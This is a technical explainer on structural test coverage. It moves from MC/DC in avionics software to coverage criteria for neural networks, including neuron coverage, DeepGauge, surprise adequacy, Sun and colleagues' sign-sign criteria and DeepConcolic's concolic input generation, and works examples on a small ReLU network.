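Whalen, Gay and colleagues proposed observable MC/DC as a remedy in 2013. A test must show that a condition affects its decision and that the effect reaches something the oracle checks. In the two-line example, this requires a test where (b = 0) is true and c is not 4, such as 1, 0 and 7. This is the fourth test from the one-line version, and it exposes the missing condition.

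When Gay and colleagues generated suites for observable MC/DC, these detected more mutants than random suites of equal size in all seven systems, with the oracle checking only outputs:

| System | Generated for observable MC/DC | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 95.7% | 88.9% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 97.5% | 77.4% |
| Lateral flight guidance | 95.3% | 90.1% |
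| Shuttle docking | 26.9% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, prescriptions | 43.3% | 12.1% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 58.3% | 15.4% |

Some of the improvement over ordinary MC/DC comes from having more tests. For the first cockpit display system, detection rose from 18.6% to 90.5%, but detection by the random suites, which differed only in size, also rose from 36.0% to 83.5%. At the larger size, the advantage over random testing is seven percentage points.

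Observable MC/DC is also harder to achieve. The generated suites met only 51% of its requirements for the docking system, compared with 92% for ordinary MC/DC. Some requirements may be impossible to meet, and a generator can keep searching for a test that doesn't exist. Gay and colleagues think this difficulty makes observable MC/DC unlikely to replace MC/DC as a target without further work.

### Checking tests and generating them

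Gay and colleagues also used MC/DC to select tests from a random pool. They went through 1,000 random tests in random order, kept only those that added coverage, and compared the resulting suites with unfiltered random suites of equal size. On the avionics systems, the filtered suites detected 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points more mutants, though the smallest of these gains could easily be due to chance. Suites generated specifically for MC/DC had detected 6 to 19 points fewer mutants than random ones on those systems. Filtering made little difference on the other three systems, where the random pool had left much of the code's logic uncovered.

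For systems like the avionics ones, MC/DC therefore works better as a check on existing tests than as a target for automatic generation. The evidence for using it as a check is weaker than the evidence against using it as a target, because the gains from filtering were small and the filtered tests were random, whereas DO-178C calls for tests written from requirements. Dupuy and Leveson followed that process and found real errors, but they had no comparison group.

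Gay and colleagues expect some developers to generate tests automatically anyway, to reach the required coverage for less money. Achieving 100% MC/DC doesn't show how developers generated the tests, although the experiments suggest that this can matter more than the coverage itself.

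## Coverage criteria defined on neurons and layers

MC/DC bases its test requirements on the conditions and decisions that a programmer wrote. A neural network has no equivalent set, so researchers must choose which internal events a coverage criterion counts. An event can be as simple as one neuron activating or as specific as one complete activation pattern, and this choice largely determines how many tests a suite needs.

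### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues count a neuron as covered if at least one test takes its output above a threshold t. For a test suite T and a network with |N| neurons,

```
NC(T) = (neurons with output > t for at least one test in T) / |N|
```

The formula printed in their paper requires the output to exceed t for all the tests, but in their experiments one test is enough.

Neuron coverage is based on the idea that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input. A neuron with an output of zero has no influence on the next layer, much as a statement that never runs has no effect on a program. To test this idea, Pei and colleagues ran pairs of handwritten digits through a network with 268 neurons, of which about 84 were active for each image. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46. Neuron coverage therefore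 responds to variety in a test suite, although this experiment doesn't test whether the variety exposes errors.

In the network with six hidden neurons, the input (0, 1) turns on A1, A3, B1 and B3, for a coverage of 67%. The input (0, −1) turns on A2, B2 and B3. Together, the two inputs turn on all six neurons, for a coverage of 100%. The input (0, 0) alone gives 100% under Sun and colleagues' convention for a sum of exactly zero, but 0% under Pei and colleagues' rule with a threshold of zero.

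Sun and colleagues consider neuron coverage too weak because a few training inputs can cover every neuron. Whether a few are enough depends on the threshold, t. With t at 0.75, the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7% of the neurons in the smallest of Pei and colleagues' digit classifiers.

### The DeepGauge criteria

With a threshold of zero, neuron coverage treats an output of 0.1 and an output of 100 as the same event. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed five criteria that take more account of the output values. For three of the criteria, the tester first runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest output. Ma and colleagues call the range between them the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region, and they expect to find errors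 in both.

To measure k-multisection neuron coverage, the tester divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach:

```
KMNC(T, k) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k * |N|)
```

Suppose the small network's training data consisted of (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0.1, 0). The ranges after ReLU would be 0 to 1 for A1 and A3, 0 to 2 for A2, 0 to 3 for B1, 0 to 12 for B2 and 0 to 8 for B3. A new test, (0.1, 0.5), outputs 0.9, 0 and 0.4 in the first layer and 2.2, 0.7 and 2.7 in the second. With k = 4 sections per neuron, the test reaches one section of each neuron's range, or 6 of 24 (25%).

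One test covers at most 1/k of the sections, because it gives each neuron only one value, so full coverage takes at least k tests. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 ImageNet photographs through two large image classifiers with k = 10,000, which meant coverage could not exceed 50%. They report 13.5% for VGG-19 and 22.8% for ResNet-50, which seem less low given that limit.

Neuron boundary coverage counts excursions outside the training range, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above it:

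```
NBC(T)  = (neurons taken above their range + neurons taken below it) / (2 * |N|)
SNAC(T) = (neurons taken above their range) / |N|
```

In the small network, the input (0, 2) doubles every output of (0, 1), which takes A1, A3, B1 and B3 above their ranges. Boundary coverage is then 4/12, or 33%, and strong activation coverage is 4/6, or 67%. All six neurons' ranges start at zero and ReLU never produces a negative value, so no test can take a neuron below its range. Boundary coverage for this network therefore cannot exceed 50%.

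These two criteria push the tester towards inputs unlike the training data. A rare but realistic road scene can raise the coverage figure, and so can an image that no camera would produce.

The other two DeepGauge criteria compare neurons within a layer, on the theory that the most active ones say most about what the layer is doing. Top-k neuron coverage is

```
TKNC(T, k) = (neurons among the k highest outputs in their layer
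              for at least one test in T) / |N|
```

With k = 1, the small network needs at least three tests for full coverage, because each layer has three neurons and only one can rank first in each test. The inputs (0.6, 1.6), (0, −1) and (−1, 0) are enough. With k = 3, every neuron is in the top three, so any single test gives 100% coverage.

Top-k neuron patterns are the distinct combinations of top neurons across all layers. Ma and colleagues report the number of patterns, not a percentage. Their 5,000 ImageNet photographs produced 4,999 patterns in both networks for k = 1, 2 and 3, so almost every photograph had its own pattern. Suites of equal size can still produce different counts. When Ma and colleagues added an equal number of adversarial images, VGG-19 produced between 8,265 and 9,989 patterns at k = 1, depending on how they generated those images. Images share patterns much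 more often in a very small network. In LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons, the 10,000 MNIST images produced only 76 patterns at k = 1.

### Activation-pattern coverage

A much stricter criterion requires a test for every activation pattern that some input can produce. Sun and colleagues call this safety coverage:

```
S(T) = (activation patterns that tests in T produce) / (patterns that any input can produce)
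```

Safety coverage has been compared to path coverage in ordinary software. The name "safety" is too strong, since the definition concerns only which neurons are on and off.

Each additional neuron doubles the number of conceivable on/off patterns. Six neurons have 2^6 = 64 patterns, and the 268 neurons of the digit classifier in Pei and colleagues' experiment would have about 5 × 10^80 if each could be on or off.

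Many of these patterns cannot occur. In the small network, A1, A2 and A3 cannot all be off. A2 is off only if x2 is positive, and A1 is then off only if x1 is negative. But A3 is off only if x1 is greater than x2, which is impossible when x1 is negative and x2 is positive. This rules out eight of the 64 patterns. Checking the rest leaves 12 that can occur, not counting any that occur only where some neuron's sum is exactly zero. The two tests that achieved 100% neuron coverage produce two of the 12, or about 17%.

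The 12 patterns divide the input plane into 12 wedges that meet at (0, 0), and some are easy to miss. One wedge is less than three degrees wide, so a tester who picked directions at random would hit it less than once in a hundred tries on average.

Working out which activation patterns are possible takes a page of algebra for a network with two inputs and six neurons. For a large network, the tester usually doesn't know how many patterns are possible, so cannot calculate the percentage that the tests cover. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that full safety coverage is NP-hard to achieve, so no known method stays fast in every case as networks grow.

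### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, argue that criteria based on counting neurons discard too much information. Boundary coverage, for example, records that a value left the training range but not how far. They propose measuring a test input's surprise, which is how much the network's activations on that input differ from its activations on the training data. In their view, a good test suite contains inputs at many levels of surprise, from familiar to very unusual.

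The measurement uses the activation trace, the list of output values of all the neurons under consideration. For the input (0, 1), the small network's trace is (1, 0, 1, 3, 0, 8). Kim and colleagues define two versions of surprise.

Likelihood-based surprise estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one:

```
density(x) = average of K(trace(x) - trace(x_i)) over the training inputs x_i
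LSA(x)     = -log(density(x))
```

K is a bell-shaped function that is large when two traces are close and almost zero when they are far apart. A trace in a crowded area has high density and low surprise. With natural logarithms, a tenfold drop in density adds about 2.3 to the surprise. To keep the calculation manageable, the tester uses a single layer and drops neurons whose values hardly vary.

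Distance-based surprise is for classifiers. It divides one distance by another:

```
DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b

dist_a = distance from trace(x) to the nearest training trace of the same class
dist_b = distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class
```

Suppose the training data consist of (0, 1) in one class and (0, −1) in another, and the network assigns (0.1, 0.5) to the class of (0, 1). The new trace is (0.9, 0, 0.4, 2.2, 0.7, 2.7). It is 5.4 from the trace of (0, 1), and the two training traces are 12.6 apart, so the surprise is 5.4/12.6, or about 0.43. If the tester uses only the first layer, the distances are 0.61 and 2.45, and the surprise falls to 0.25.

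Kim and colleagues don't recommend the distance-based version for tasks without classes, such as predicting a steering angle. A trace can be far from one training trace and still be close to many others, and without class boundaries there is no second distance to compare with.

To get a coverage figure, the tester chooses an upper limit U, divides the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets, and counts the buckets that contain at least one test:

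```
SC(T) = (buckets that contain the surprise value of at least one test) / n
```

With U = 1 and n = 10, the example test fills one of the ten buckets, which gives 10% coverage. Surprise has no natural maximum, so the tester must choose the upper limit U by judging how surprising an input can be and still be relevant to the application. Kim and colleagues point out that a picture of a traffic sign would have a very high surprise value for a classifier of animal photographs but would not be a useful test of it.

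### Choices behind a reported figure

Each criterion leaves something for the tester to decide. The last column gives the fewest tests that could reach 100% coverage in the best case.

| Criterion | Main choices | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Threshold, scaling | 1 |
| k-multisection | k, training data | k |
| Neuron boundary | Training data, any added margin | 2 |
| Top-k neuron | k | Neurons in the widest layer, divided by k |
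| Activation pattern | Whether zero counts as on | One per possible pattern |
| Surprise | Version, layer, U, n | n |

**Threshold and scaling.** Pei and colleagues use thresholds of 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments of the same paper. For some networks they also rescale the outputs within each layer, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. These choices change the figure for (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the small network:

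| Rule | Neurons covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Output above 0 | All six | 100% |
| Output above 0.75 | All six | 100% |
| Output above 2 | B1, B2, B3 | 50% |
| Rescaled output above 0.75 | All except B1 | 83% |

After rescaling, B1 no longer counts as covered because its output of 3 for (0, 1) is small next to B3's output of 8. Whether a neuron is covered now depends on the outputs of the other neurons in its layer.

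Without rescaling, a threshold above zero has a different problem. If we multiply the weights going into A1 by ten and divide the weights going out by ten, the network computes the same function. But A1's output for (0, 1) rises from 1 to 10, which passes a threshold of 2, so the same tests now give 67% coverage instead of 50%.

Most image classifiers contain convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image. Each filter produces a grid of values called a channel. A tester can count each value in the grid as a neuron or the whole channel as a single neuron.

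*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a guide to the test generator DeepConcolic and related tools, counts each position in a channel as a neuron. Its example network, which classifies pictures of clothing, therefore has 26,916 neurons in its ReLU layers. Counting channels instead would give 196. Pei and colleagues list neuron totals that match a count by channel. They give 14,888 neurons for the image classifier VGG-16, whose convolutional layers alone have about 13.5 million positions.

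Counting by channel also requires a rule for reducing a grid of values to one. If one of a channel's 676 positions has the value 7 and the rest are zero, the maximum is 7 and the average is about 0.01. The channel therefore passes a threshold of 0.75 by its maximum but not by its average. It also fails filter coverage, a 2021 criterion that requires more than half of the positions to be positive.

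In a fully connected layer, each neuron receives every value from the previous layer. Pei and colleagues found some neurons in these layers very hard to activate, so they excluded the layers when they measured how long their tool took to reach 100% coverage. Fully connected layers contain 9,192 of the 14,888 neurons in VGG-16, so 100% coverage in that measurement means covering the other 38% of the network's neurons. Berthier and colleagues let the user choose the layers, and in one example they use only the first ReLU layer to keep the running time reasonable.

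When Ma and colleagues divided the range of each neuron in LeNet-1 into 1,000 sections (k = 1,000), the MNIST test images covered 64.5% of the sections. With k = 10,000, they covered 37.3%. The same images gave 43.3% boundary coverage, which fell to 8.7% when Ma and colleagues moved each boundary outwards by one standard deviation of the neuron's output. A single odd training image can also widen a neuron's range and make the boundary harder to cross.

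Papers also use the same name for different quantities. Sun and colleagues simplify boundary coverage by considering only upper limits, which makes it the same as Ma and colleagues' strong activation coverage. On LeNet-4, another digit classifier, the MNIST test images reach 9.1% boundary coverage by Ma and colleagues' definition and 13.5% strong activation coverage. The two papers also define multisection coverage differently. If tests reach 999 of a neuron's 1,000 sections, Ma and colleagues count the neuron as 99.9% covered, while Sun and colleagues count it as not covered.

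A coverage percentage is therefore hard to interpret without these details, and percentages from two papers may not be comparable even when both use the term "neuron coverage".

### How the family has grown

The tables in Guo and colleagues' 2025 survey list 79 coverage criteria. Of these, 48 are defined on the internals of feed-forward networks, 21 are for other designs such as recurrent networks and reinforcement learning agents, and ten use only a model's inputs or outputs. Among the 48, 21 date from 2017 to 2019 and 14 from 2023. The number of papers on coverage-guided testing dipped in 2021, which Guo and colleagues connect with growing doubts about whether the existing criteria were reliable.

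The survey classifies the criteria by how much access to the network they require. About 73% are grey-box, which means they need the neurons' outputs but not the weights. Another 14% are white-box and also use weights or gradients, for instance to identify the neurons that contributed most to a decision. The remaining 13% are black-box. Some of these divide up the space of possible inputs, while others check that the tests include enough cases near the boundary between two labels.

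About half of the 48 criteria for feed-forward networks use information from the training data. This ties the coverage figure to what the network has learned, but the same tests can give a different figure if the tester records the ranges on other data. Most criteria give a percentage. A few, such as top-k patterns, give a number with no fixed maximum, which makes it hard to set a target or compare networks.

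According to the survey, only three of the 48 criteria have no free parameters: neuron boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage and NeuraL Coverage, a 2023 criterion based on how outputs within a layer vary together. Even three may be too high a count, since neuron boundary coverage changed a lot when Ma and colleagues moved the boundaries.

The criteria also differ in which part of the network they describe. Sixteen concern individual neurons, 13 concern whole layers, two concern the connections between neurons, and 17 concern activity passing from one layer to another. This last group includes surprise coverage and the criteria that Sun and colleagues modelled on MC/DC, such as sign-sign coverage.

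## Adapting MC/DC to neural networks

MC/DC tests whether each condition can change the outcome of its decision. Neuron coverage and the DeepGauge criteria don't measure a comparable effect between neurons, because they are based on single neurons or on comparisons within a layer. In 2018 Sun and colleagues proposed four criteria for testing the effect of one neuron on another. The journal version, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), describes them as the first to capture and quantify the causal relationships in a network.

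### Neurons as decisions

A Boolean decision combines several conditions into one outcome, much as a neuron combines the outputs of the previous layer into one sum. Sun and colleagues therefore treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. In the small network, B1 is a decision with three conditions, A1, A2 and A3. A neuron switching on or off corresponds to a condition or decision becoming true or false.

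Sun and colleagues also rely on research suggesting that neurons in deeper layers represent more complex attributes of the input. For example, one neuron might respond to curved edges and a neuron in the next layer to wheels. Neuron coverage requires only that each neuron activate at some point. Sun and colleagues also want tests that show the simpler feature affecting the more complex one.

Tests must cover pairs of neurons, each made up of a condition neuron and a decision neuron in the next layer. The small network has nine such pairs between its hidden layers.

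### Four ways to cover a pair

A test suite covers a pair if the required changes occur between two of its inputs. Each criterion's name gives the change in the condition neuron, then the change in the decision neuron. "Sign" means the neuron switches on or off. "Value" means it keeps its on/off state but its sum changes significantly.

| Criterion | Condition neuron | Rest of its layer | Decision neuron |
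|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | Switches | Keeps its states | Switches |
| Value-sign (VS) | Changes value only | Keeps its states | Switches |
| Sign-value (SV) | Switches | Keeps its states | Changes value only |
| Value-value (VV) | Changes value only | Keeps its states | Changes value only |

SS coverage is the closest to MC/DC. Sun and colleagues illustrate it with the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), and with the pair that they write as n(2,1) and n(3,1), which is A1 and B1 here:

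| Input | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 on | 0 on | −0.1 off | 0.8 on | 1.2 on | −0.4 off |
| (0, −1) | −1 off | 2 on | −1 off | −14 off | 12 on | 8 on |
| Switches? | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A1 is the only neuron in its layer that switches, and B1 switches as well, so the two inputs SS-cover the pair (A1, B1). They also cover (A1, B3), but not (A1, B2), because B2 stays on.

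The other three criteria cover changes that SS coverage misses. VS coverage, for instance, counts cases where a decision neuron switches although no neuron in the previous layer does. Between (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1), A1, A2 and A3 all keep their states, but B3 falls from 8 to −0.5.

SV and VV coverage count large changes in a decision neuron that doesn't switch. Sun and colleagues include them because of adversarial examples, where the new label comes directly from changed values in the last hidden layer. Their example for SV coverage is the pair (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1), between which A1 switches on and B2 falls from 12 to 2.1 but stays on. For VV coverage, they use (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5), between which no neuron in the first layer switches and B3 falls from 8 to 2.7.

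The tester decides what counts as a significant change by choosing a value function, which takes a neuron and two inputs and returns true or false. With u(x) for the neuron's sum before ReLU on input x, some possibilities are

```
absolute change:  |u(x) - u(y)| >= d
relative change:  u(x)/u(y) > d  or  u(x)/u(y) < 1/d
upper bound:      u(y) > d
```

Any function works if a computer can evaluate it quickly. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's sum to grow by a factor of at least two for SV coverage and at least five for VV coverage, choices they describe as empirical.

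VS and VV coverage also need a value function for the condition neuron, but this was left unspecified in the experiments to save time. Without it, VS coverage doesn't distinguish between condition neurons, so the inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1) cover (A1, B3), (A2, B3) and (A3, B3) at once. Sun and colleagues acknowledge in an early version of the proposal, where they call the criterion distance-sign coverage, that covering one pair covers every other pair with the same decision neuron.

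All four criteria use the same coverage ratio:

```
M(T) = (neuron pairs covered by some two inputs in T) / (all neuron pairs)
```

The inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) SS-cover two of the nine pairs between the hidden layers, or 22%. The general formula also counts pairs that involve the inputs or the output scores, and these can make up most of the total. One of Sun and colleagues' digit classifiers has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, and ten outputs. That makes 56,018 pairs, of which 52,528 have a pixel as the condition. A coverage figure for this network could therefore mostly reflect its first layer of weights.

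The journal version replaces single neurons with features, which are sets of neurons. A feature switches only if every neuron in it switches. In principle, a tester could choose sets that correspond to something recognisable in an image, but Sun and colleagues used arbitrary sets as conditions when testing the image classifier VGG-16. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) uses whole feature maps, the channels of a convolutional layer, to make the criteria easier to apply to large models.

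### How the criteria rank

Sun and colleagues call one criterion weaker than another if every test suite that reaches 100% coverage under the stronger criterion also reaches 100% under the weaker one.

Neuron coverage is weaker than SS coverage because any suite with full SS coverage also has full neuron coverage. For any neuron in the second hidden layer, such as B2, the suite covers a pair such as (A1, B2), so it contains two inputs where B2 is on for one and off for the other. Neuron coverage requires only that B2 be on for some input. A1 is covered too, because the pair's condition neuron also switches between the two inputs.

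The reverse isn't true. The inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) turn on all six neurons, but A1, A2 and A3 all switch between them, so SS coverage is zero. Leaving aside inputs that make some neuron's sum exactly zero, full SS coverage of the nine pairs takes at least eight inputs. One suite that achieves it is

```
(2, 1)   (1, 2)   (-1, 1)   (-20, -1)   (-2, -1)   (0, -1)   (1, -1)   (3, -1)
```

Covering every activation pattern takes 12. On this network, SS coverage is therefore much more demanding than neuron coverage and somewhat less demanding than activation-pattern coverage.

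Sun and colleagues state as a theorem that SS coverage is weaker than activation-pattern coverage. Their proof is that a suite with every possible pattern must include the patterns that SS coverage needs. The proof assumes that every pair can be covered. If we change the −7 in the small network's weights to 7, all the weights into B1 are positive and B1 is on for every input. No suite can then cover the three pairs with B1 as the decision neuron, so a suite with every possible activation pattern would have only 67% SS coverage. The theorem holds if the coverage ratio leaves out impossible pairs, but the tester would have to identify them first.

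The appendix to *Testing Deep Neural Networks* proves several more rankings, most of which depend on a condition:

| Weaker criterion | Stronger criterion | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | VS | Pairs with an input as the condition count |
| Neuron | Multisection | No neuron outputs only zero on the training data |
| Multisection | SV and VV | Suitable value function |
| Neuron boundary | SV and VV | Suitable value function |
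| Top-k neuron | VS and VV | Suitable value function |

A "suitable" value function is one that contains the weaker criterion. For boundary coverage, it returns true when the second input takes the decision neuron above its training maximum, regardless of the first input. This shows that the definitions are flexible, but it doesn't rank the versions that Sun and colleagues ran. Their rule for SV coverage treats a change in a neuron's sum from −1 to −2 as twofold growth, even though the neuron is off both times. A test suite could therefore reach full SV coverage without ever turning on some neurons in the last hidden layer.

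The rankings also apply only at 100% coverage, which Sun and colleagues say is rarely achieved in practice. A suite with 90% SS coverage may still leave a neuron inactive in every test.

### Does the condition neuron act independently?

According to Sun and colleagues, SS coverage provides evidence that switching the condition neuron independently affects the decision neuron. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) later repeated the claim, explaining that the other neurons in the layer must keep their signs "to ensure that the change is independent".

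Arithmetic on the example for (A1, B1) shows that keeping the signs doesn't ensure this. B1 adds up the outputs of A1, A2 and A3, multiplied by their weights, so its fall from 0.8 to −14 splits exactly into three parts:

| Neuron | Output for (0.1, 0) | Output for (0, −1) | Weight into B1 | Effect on B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | −0.8 |
| A2 | 0 | 2 | −7 | −14 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

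A2 accounts for about 95% of the fall in B1. If A1 alone switched off, B1 would drop to 0, which still counts as on. If A2 alone rose to 2 and A1 stayed at 0.4, B1 would drop to −13.2 and switch off. The change in A1 is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to switch B1 off.

SS coverage nevertheless credits A1, because A2 counts as on for both inputs. The pair (A2, B1) gets no credit under any of the four criteria, because SS and SV coverage require A2 to switch, and VS and VV coverage require A1 not to switch.

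The problem can also occur without the two exact zeros that the example depends on. If B1 has a bias of 1 and (0.1, −0.01) replaces (0.1, 0), the outputs of A1, A2 and A3 are 0.39, 0.02 and 0, and B1's sum is 1.64. For (0, −1), B1's sum is −13. The two inputs still SS-cover (A1, B1), but switching off A1 alone would only reduce B1's sum from 1.64 to 0.86, so B1 would stay on. If the weight from A1 to B1 were zero, A1 would have no influence on B1, but B1's sum would still go from 0.86 to −13 and the pair would still count as covered.

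In the example for SV coverage, B2 falls from 12 to 2.1 when the condition neuron, A1, switches on. The fall comes from A2, whose output drops from 2 to 0.2 and lowers B2 by 10.8. A1's own change raises B2 by 0.9, because its weight into B2 is positive.

In the VV example, a pair can count as covered even though its first neuron contributes nothing to the second. Sun and colleagues say that (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5) cover (A2, B3) if the value functions allow it. A2's sum before ReLU changes by a factor of two, from −2 to −1, but A2 is inactive both times and passes zero to B3.

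If a Boolean condition such as (b = 0) is true in two tests, the decision receives the same value from it both times. But a ReLU neuron that stays on can pass on 0.02 in one test and 2 in the next. Masking MC/DC lets other conditions change only if their changes cannot affect the outcome, while SS coverage allows changes that determine it.

Using inputs that are closer together doesn't necessarily help. Unlike a Boolean condition, ReLU has no jump at its switching point, so a neuron that only just switches off had an output of almost zero beforehand. In the original network, which has no biases, dividing both inputs by ten divides every value by ten. B1 then goes from 0.08 to −1.4, and A2 still accounts for 95% of the change.

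Some pairs of inputs do show an independent effect. Between (3, −1) and (0, −1), A1's output drops from 11 to 0, while A2 stays at 2 and A3 stays off. B1 falls from 8 to −14, entirely because of A1. SS coverage gives this pair no more weight than the original example.

A stricter criterion could require the other neurons' outputs to stay exactly the same, but this would be very hard to satisfy in a wide layer. In the first hidden layer, if at least as many neurons are on as the network has inputs, fixing their outputs normally fixes the input. A check that needs less computation is to recalculate the decision neuron's sum with only the condition neuron's output changed, and to reject the pair of inputs if the decision neuron doesn't switch.

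The examples don't show how often SS coverage credits the wrong neuron in trained networks. But wide layers make this mistake easier, because hundreds of other neurons can change their values while keeping their states.

In the closest published criticism, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) object that Sun and colleagues' criteria leave out combinations of outputs within a layer, although the next layer depends on them. Their alternative criterion takes two neurons from one layer and one from the next, and requires tests to produce every on/off combination for each pair among the three. On three small digit classifiers, ten random inputs achieved an average of 8.9% coverage under this criterion, compared with 30.5% neuron coverage.

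This tests more combinations, but it also records only whether neurons are on or off. Outputs of 0.02 and 2 count as the same state, so the criterion can't be used to identify which neuron caused a switch.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that copying MC/DC directly misses some of a network's behaviour. Ben Braiek and Khomh explain that SS coverage cannot catch all the interactions between layers because neuron outputs are continuous, which is why the other three criteria exist. These criteria cover effects that SS coverage misses, but they don't correct the cases where it attributes an effect to the wrong neuron.

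### Point by point against MC/DC

| | MC/DC | SS coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Link to requirements | Programmers write conditions to implement requirements | Training sets the weights, and no requirement mentions a neuron |
| Uncovered item | Points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or dead or deactivated code | Has no agreed meaning and may be impossible to cover |
| Independence | Other conditions stay fixed or cannot affect the outcome | Other neurons keep their states, but their values can decide the outcome |
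| Number of items | One per condition | One per neuron pair |

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) argue in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* that the conditions in MC/DC describe scenarios. In the frost-protection routine, for example, `temperature < 5` separates cold weather from mild weather. An engineer can't choose which scenario a neuron represents and can only try to work out afterwards what it responds to. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka therefore think that covering a network's internals is less likely to bring direct benefits than covering the input scenarios, although they call the two approaches complementary.

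The argument is weaker if neurons represent recognisable features, as Sun and colleagues suggest. But the arbitrary sets of neurons they used for VGG-16 don't depend on that interpretation.

**Uncovered items.** When SS coverage leaves a neuron pair uncovered, the tester can search for two more inputs that cover it, but a failed search doesn't show whether the pair is impossible to cover or just hard to cover. Even a proof that it's impossible may not indicate a fault. For example, B1 in the modified network is always on, which isn't necessarily wrong. The nearest equivalent to dead code is a neuron that is off for every input, which a developer could remove without changing the network's output.

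Two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million pairs to cover, with one neuron from each layer in every pair. In MC/DC terms, the second layer consists of 1,000 decisions with 1,000 conditions each. Most of the expressions that Chilenski counted in avionics software had a single condition. Sekhon and Fleming's criterion would require covering about 500 million groups of three neurons for the same two layers.

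To reduce the number of pairs, Sun and colleagues suggest keeping only those with the largest weights into each decision neuron, because those condition neurons are likely to have more influence. Keeping ten per decision neuron would cut the million pairs to 10,000. In the small network, keeping one per decision neuron would leave (A2, B1), (A2, B2) and (A3, B3). This drops the pair from the SS example and keeps the one that explains the change. Crediting a change to the wrong condition neuron becomes less likely but is still possible, since a neuron with a large weight may barely change its output.

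The amount of computation required has also limited independent research on these criteria. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) left them out of its main study because of their "huge costs" and tried SS coverage only in a small additional experiment. Even measuring SS coverage on an existing test suite involves comparing inputs in pairs, and 10,000 images form about 50 million pairs.

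Most of those pairs are unlikely to be useful. SS coverage requires exactly one neuron in the condition neuron's layer to switch, but the averages from Pei and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits imply that about 20 neurons switched between two images of the same digit. A tester therefore usually has to construct inputs to reach high SS coverage.

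## How concolic testing generates inputs for a neural network

Concolic testing is one way to construct inputs that switch particular neurons. The name combines "concrete" and "symbolic" because the tester runs the system on an actual input, then uses algebra to work out how to change that input to make the next run go differently.

Concolic testing comes from ordinary software, where the usual references are two tools from 2005. Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen wrote DART (directed automated random testing), and Sen, Marinov and Agha wrote CUTE, a concolic unit testing engine for C.

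### Two branches in an ordinary program

Suppose a program contains this routine:

```
def check(a, b):
    if b == 3*a + 1:
        if a > 50:
            crash()
```

Random testing is very unlikely to find the crash, because only one value of b passes the first test for each value of a. A concolic tester can start from any input, such as a = 4 and b = 9, and reach the crash on the third run:

| Run | a, b | First test | Second test | Conditions to solve for the next run |
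|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 9 | False | Not reached | b = 3a + 1 |
| 2 | 4, 13 | True | False | b = 3a + 1 and a > 50 |
| 3 | 51, 154 | True | True | None left |

After each run, the tester picks a branch, keeps the conditions that led to it and reverses the condition at that branch. A constraint solver then looks for values that satisfy the resulting conditions, or reports that there are none.

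Purely symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns throughout, and its formulas grow with the program. Concrete runs take little compute and let the solver work on one path at a time. When the solver can't handle an operation, the tester can substitute the value from the last run and treat it as a constant. The program may not follow the intended path on the input the solver then returns, so the tester has to run it to check.

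Real programs have far too many paths to test them all, so a concolic tester's performance depends heavily on the rule it uses to choose the next branch.

### The DeepConcolic algorithm

If we write a ReLU network as a program with one if-statement per neuron, each activation pattern is a path through the program. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced the tool DeepConcolic, argues that concolic testing suits these networks because images have too many pixels for random testing to be efficient, and the networks have too many activation patterns for symbolic execution to cover.

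DeepConcolic takes its goals as a list of logical formulas, called coverage requirements. For the small network, three of them could be:

```
Neuron coverage of B3:       there is an input x for which B3 is on

SS coverage of (A1, B3):     there are inputs x and y between which
                             A1 switches, B3 switches,
                             and A2 and A3 keep their states

Boundary coverage of B3:     there is an input x for which B3's sum exceeds h
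```

Each formula is true if there is an input, or a pair of inputs, that satisfies certain linear conditions on the neurons' values. Because all the formulas have this form, one algorithm can handle criteria that previously had separate tools.

The algorithm starts with a suite that can be as small as one input, and repeats these steps:

1. Remove the requirements that the suite already meets.
2. Choose a remaining requirement and the existing test that comes closest to meeting it.
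3. Solve for a new input that is near this test and meets the requirement.
4. Add the new input to the suite if it is close enough to a correctly labelled one. Otherwise, return to step 2, and give up on the requirement when the search has used its computing budget.

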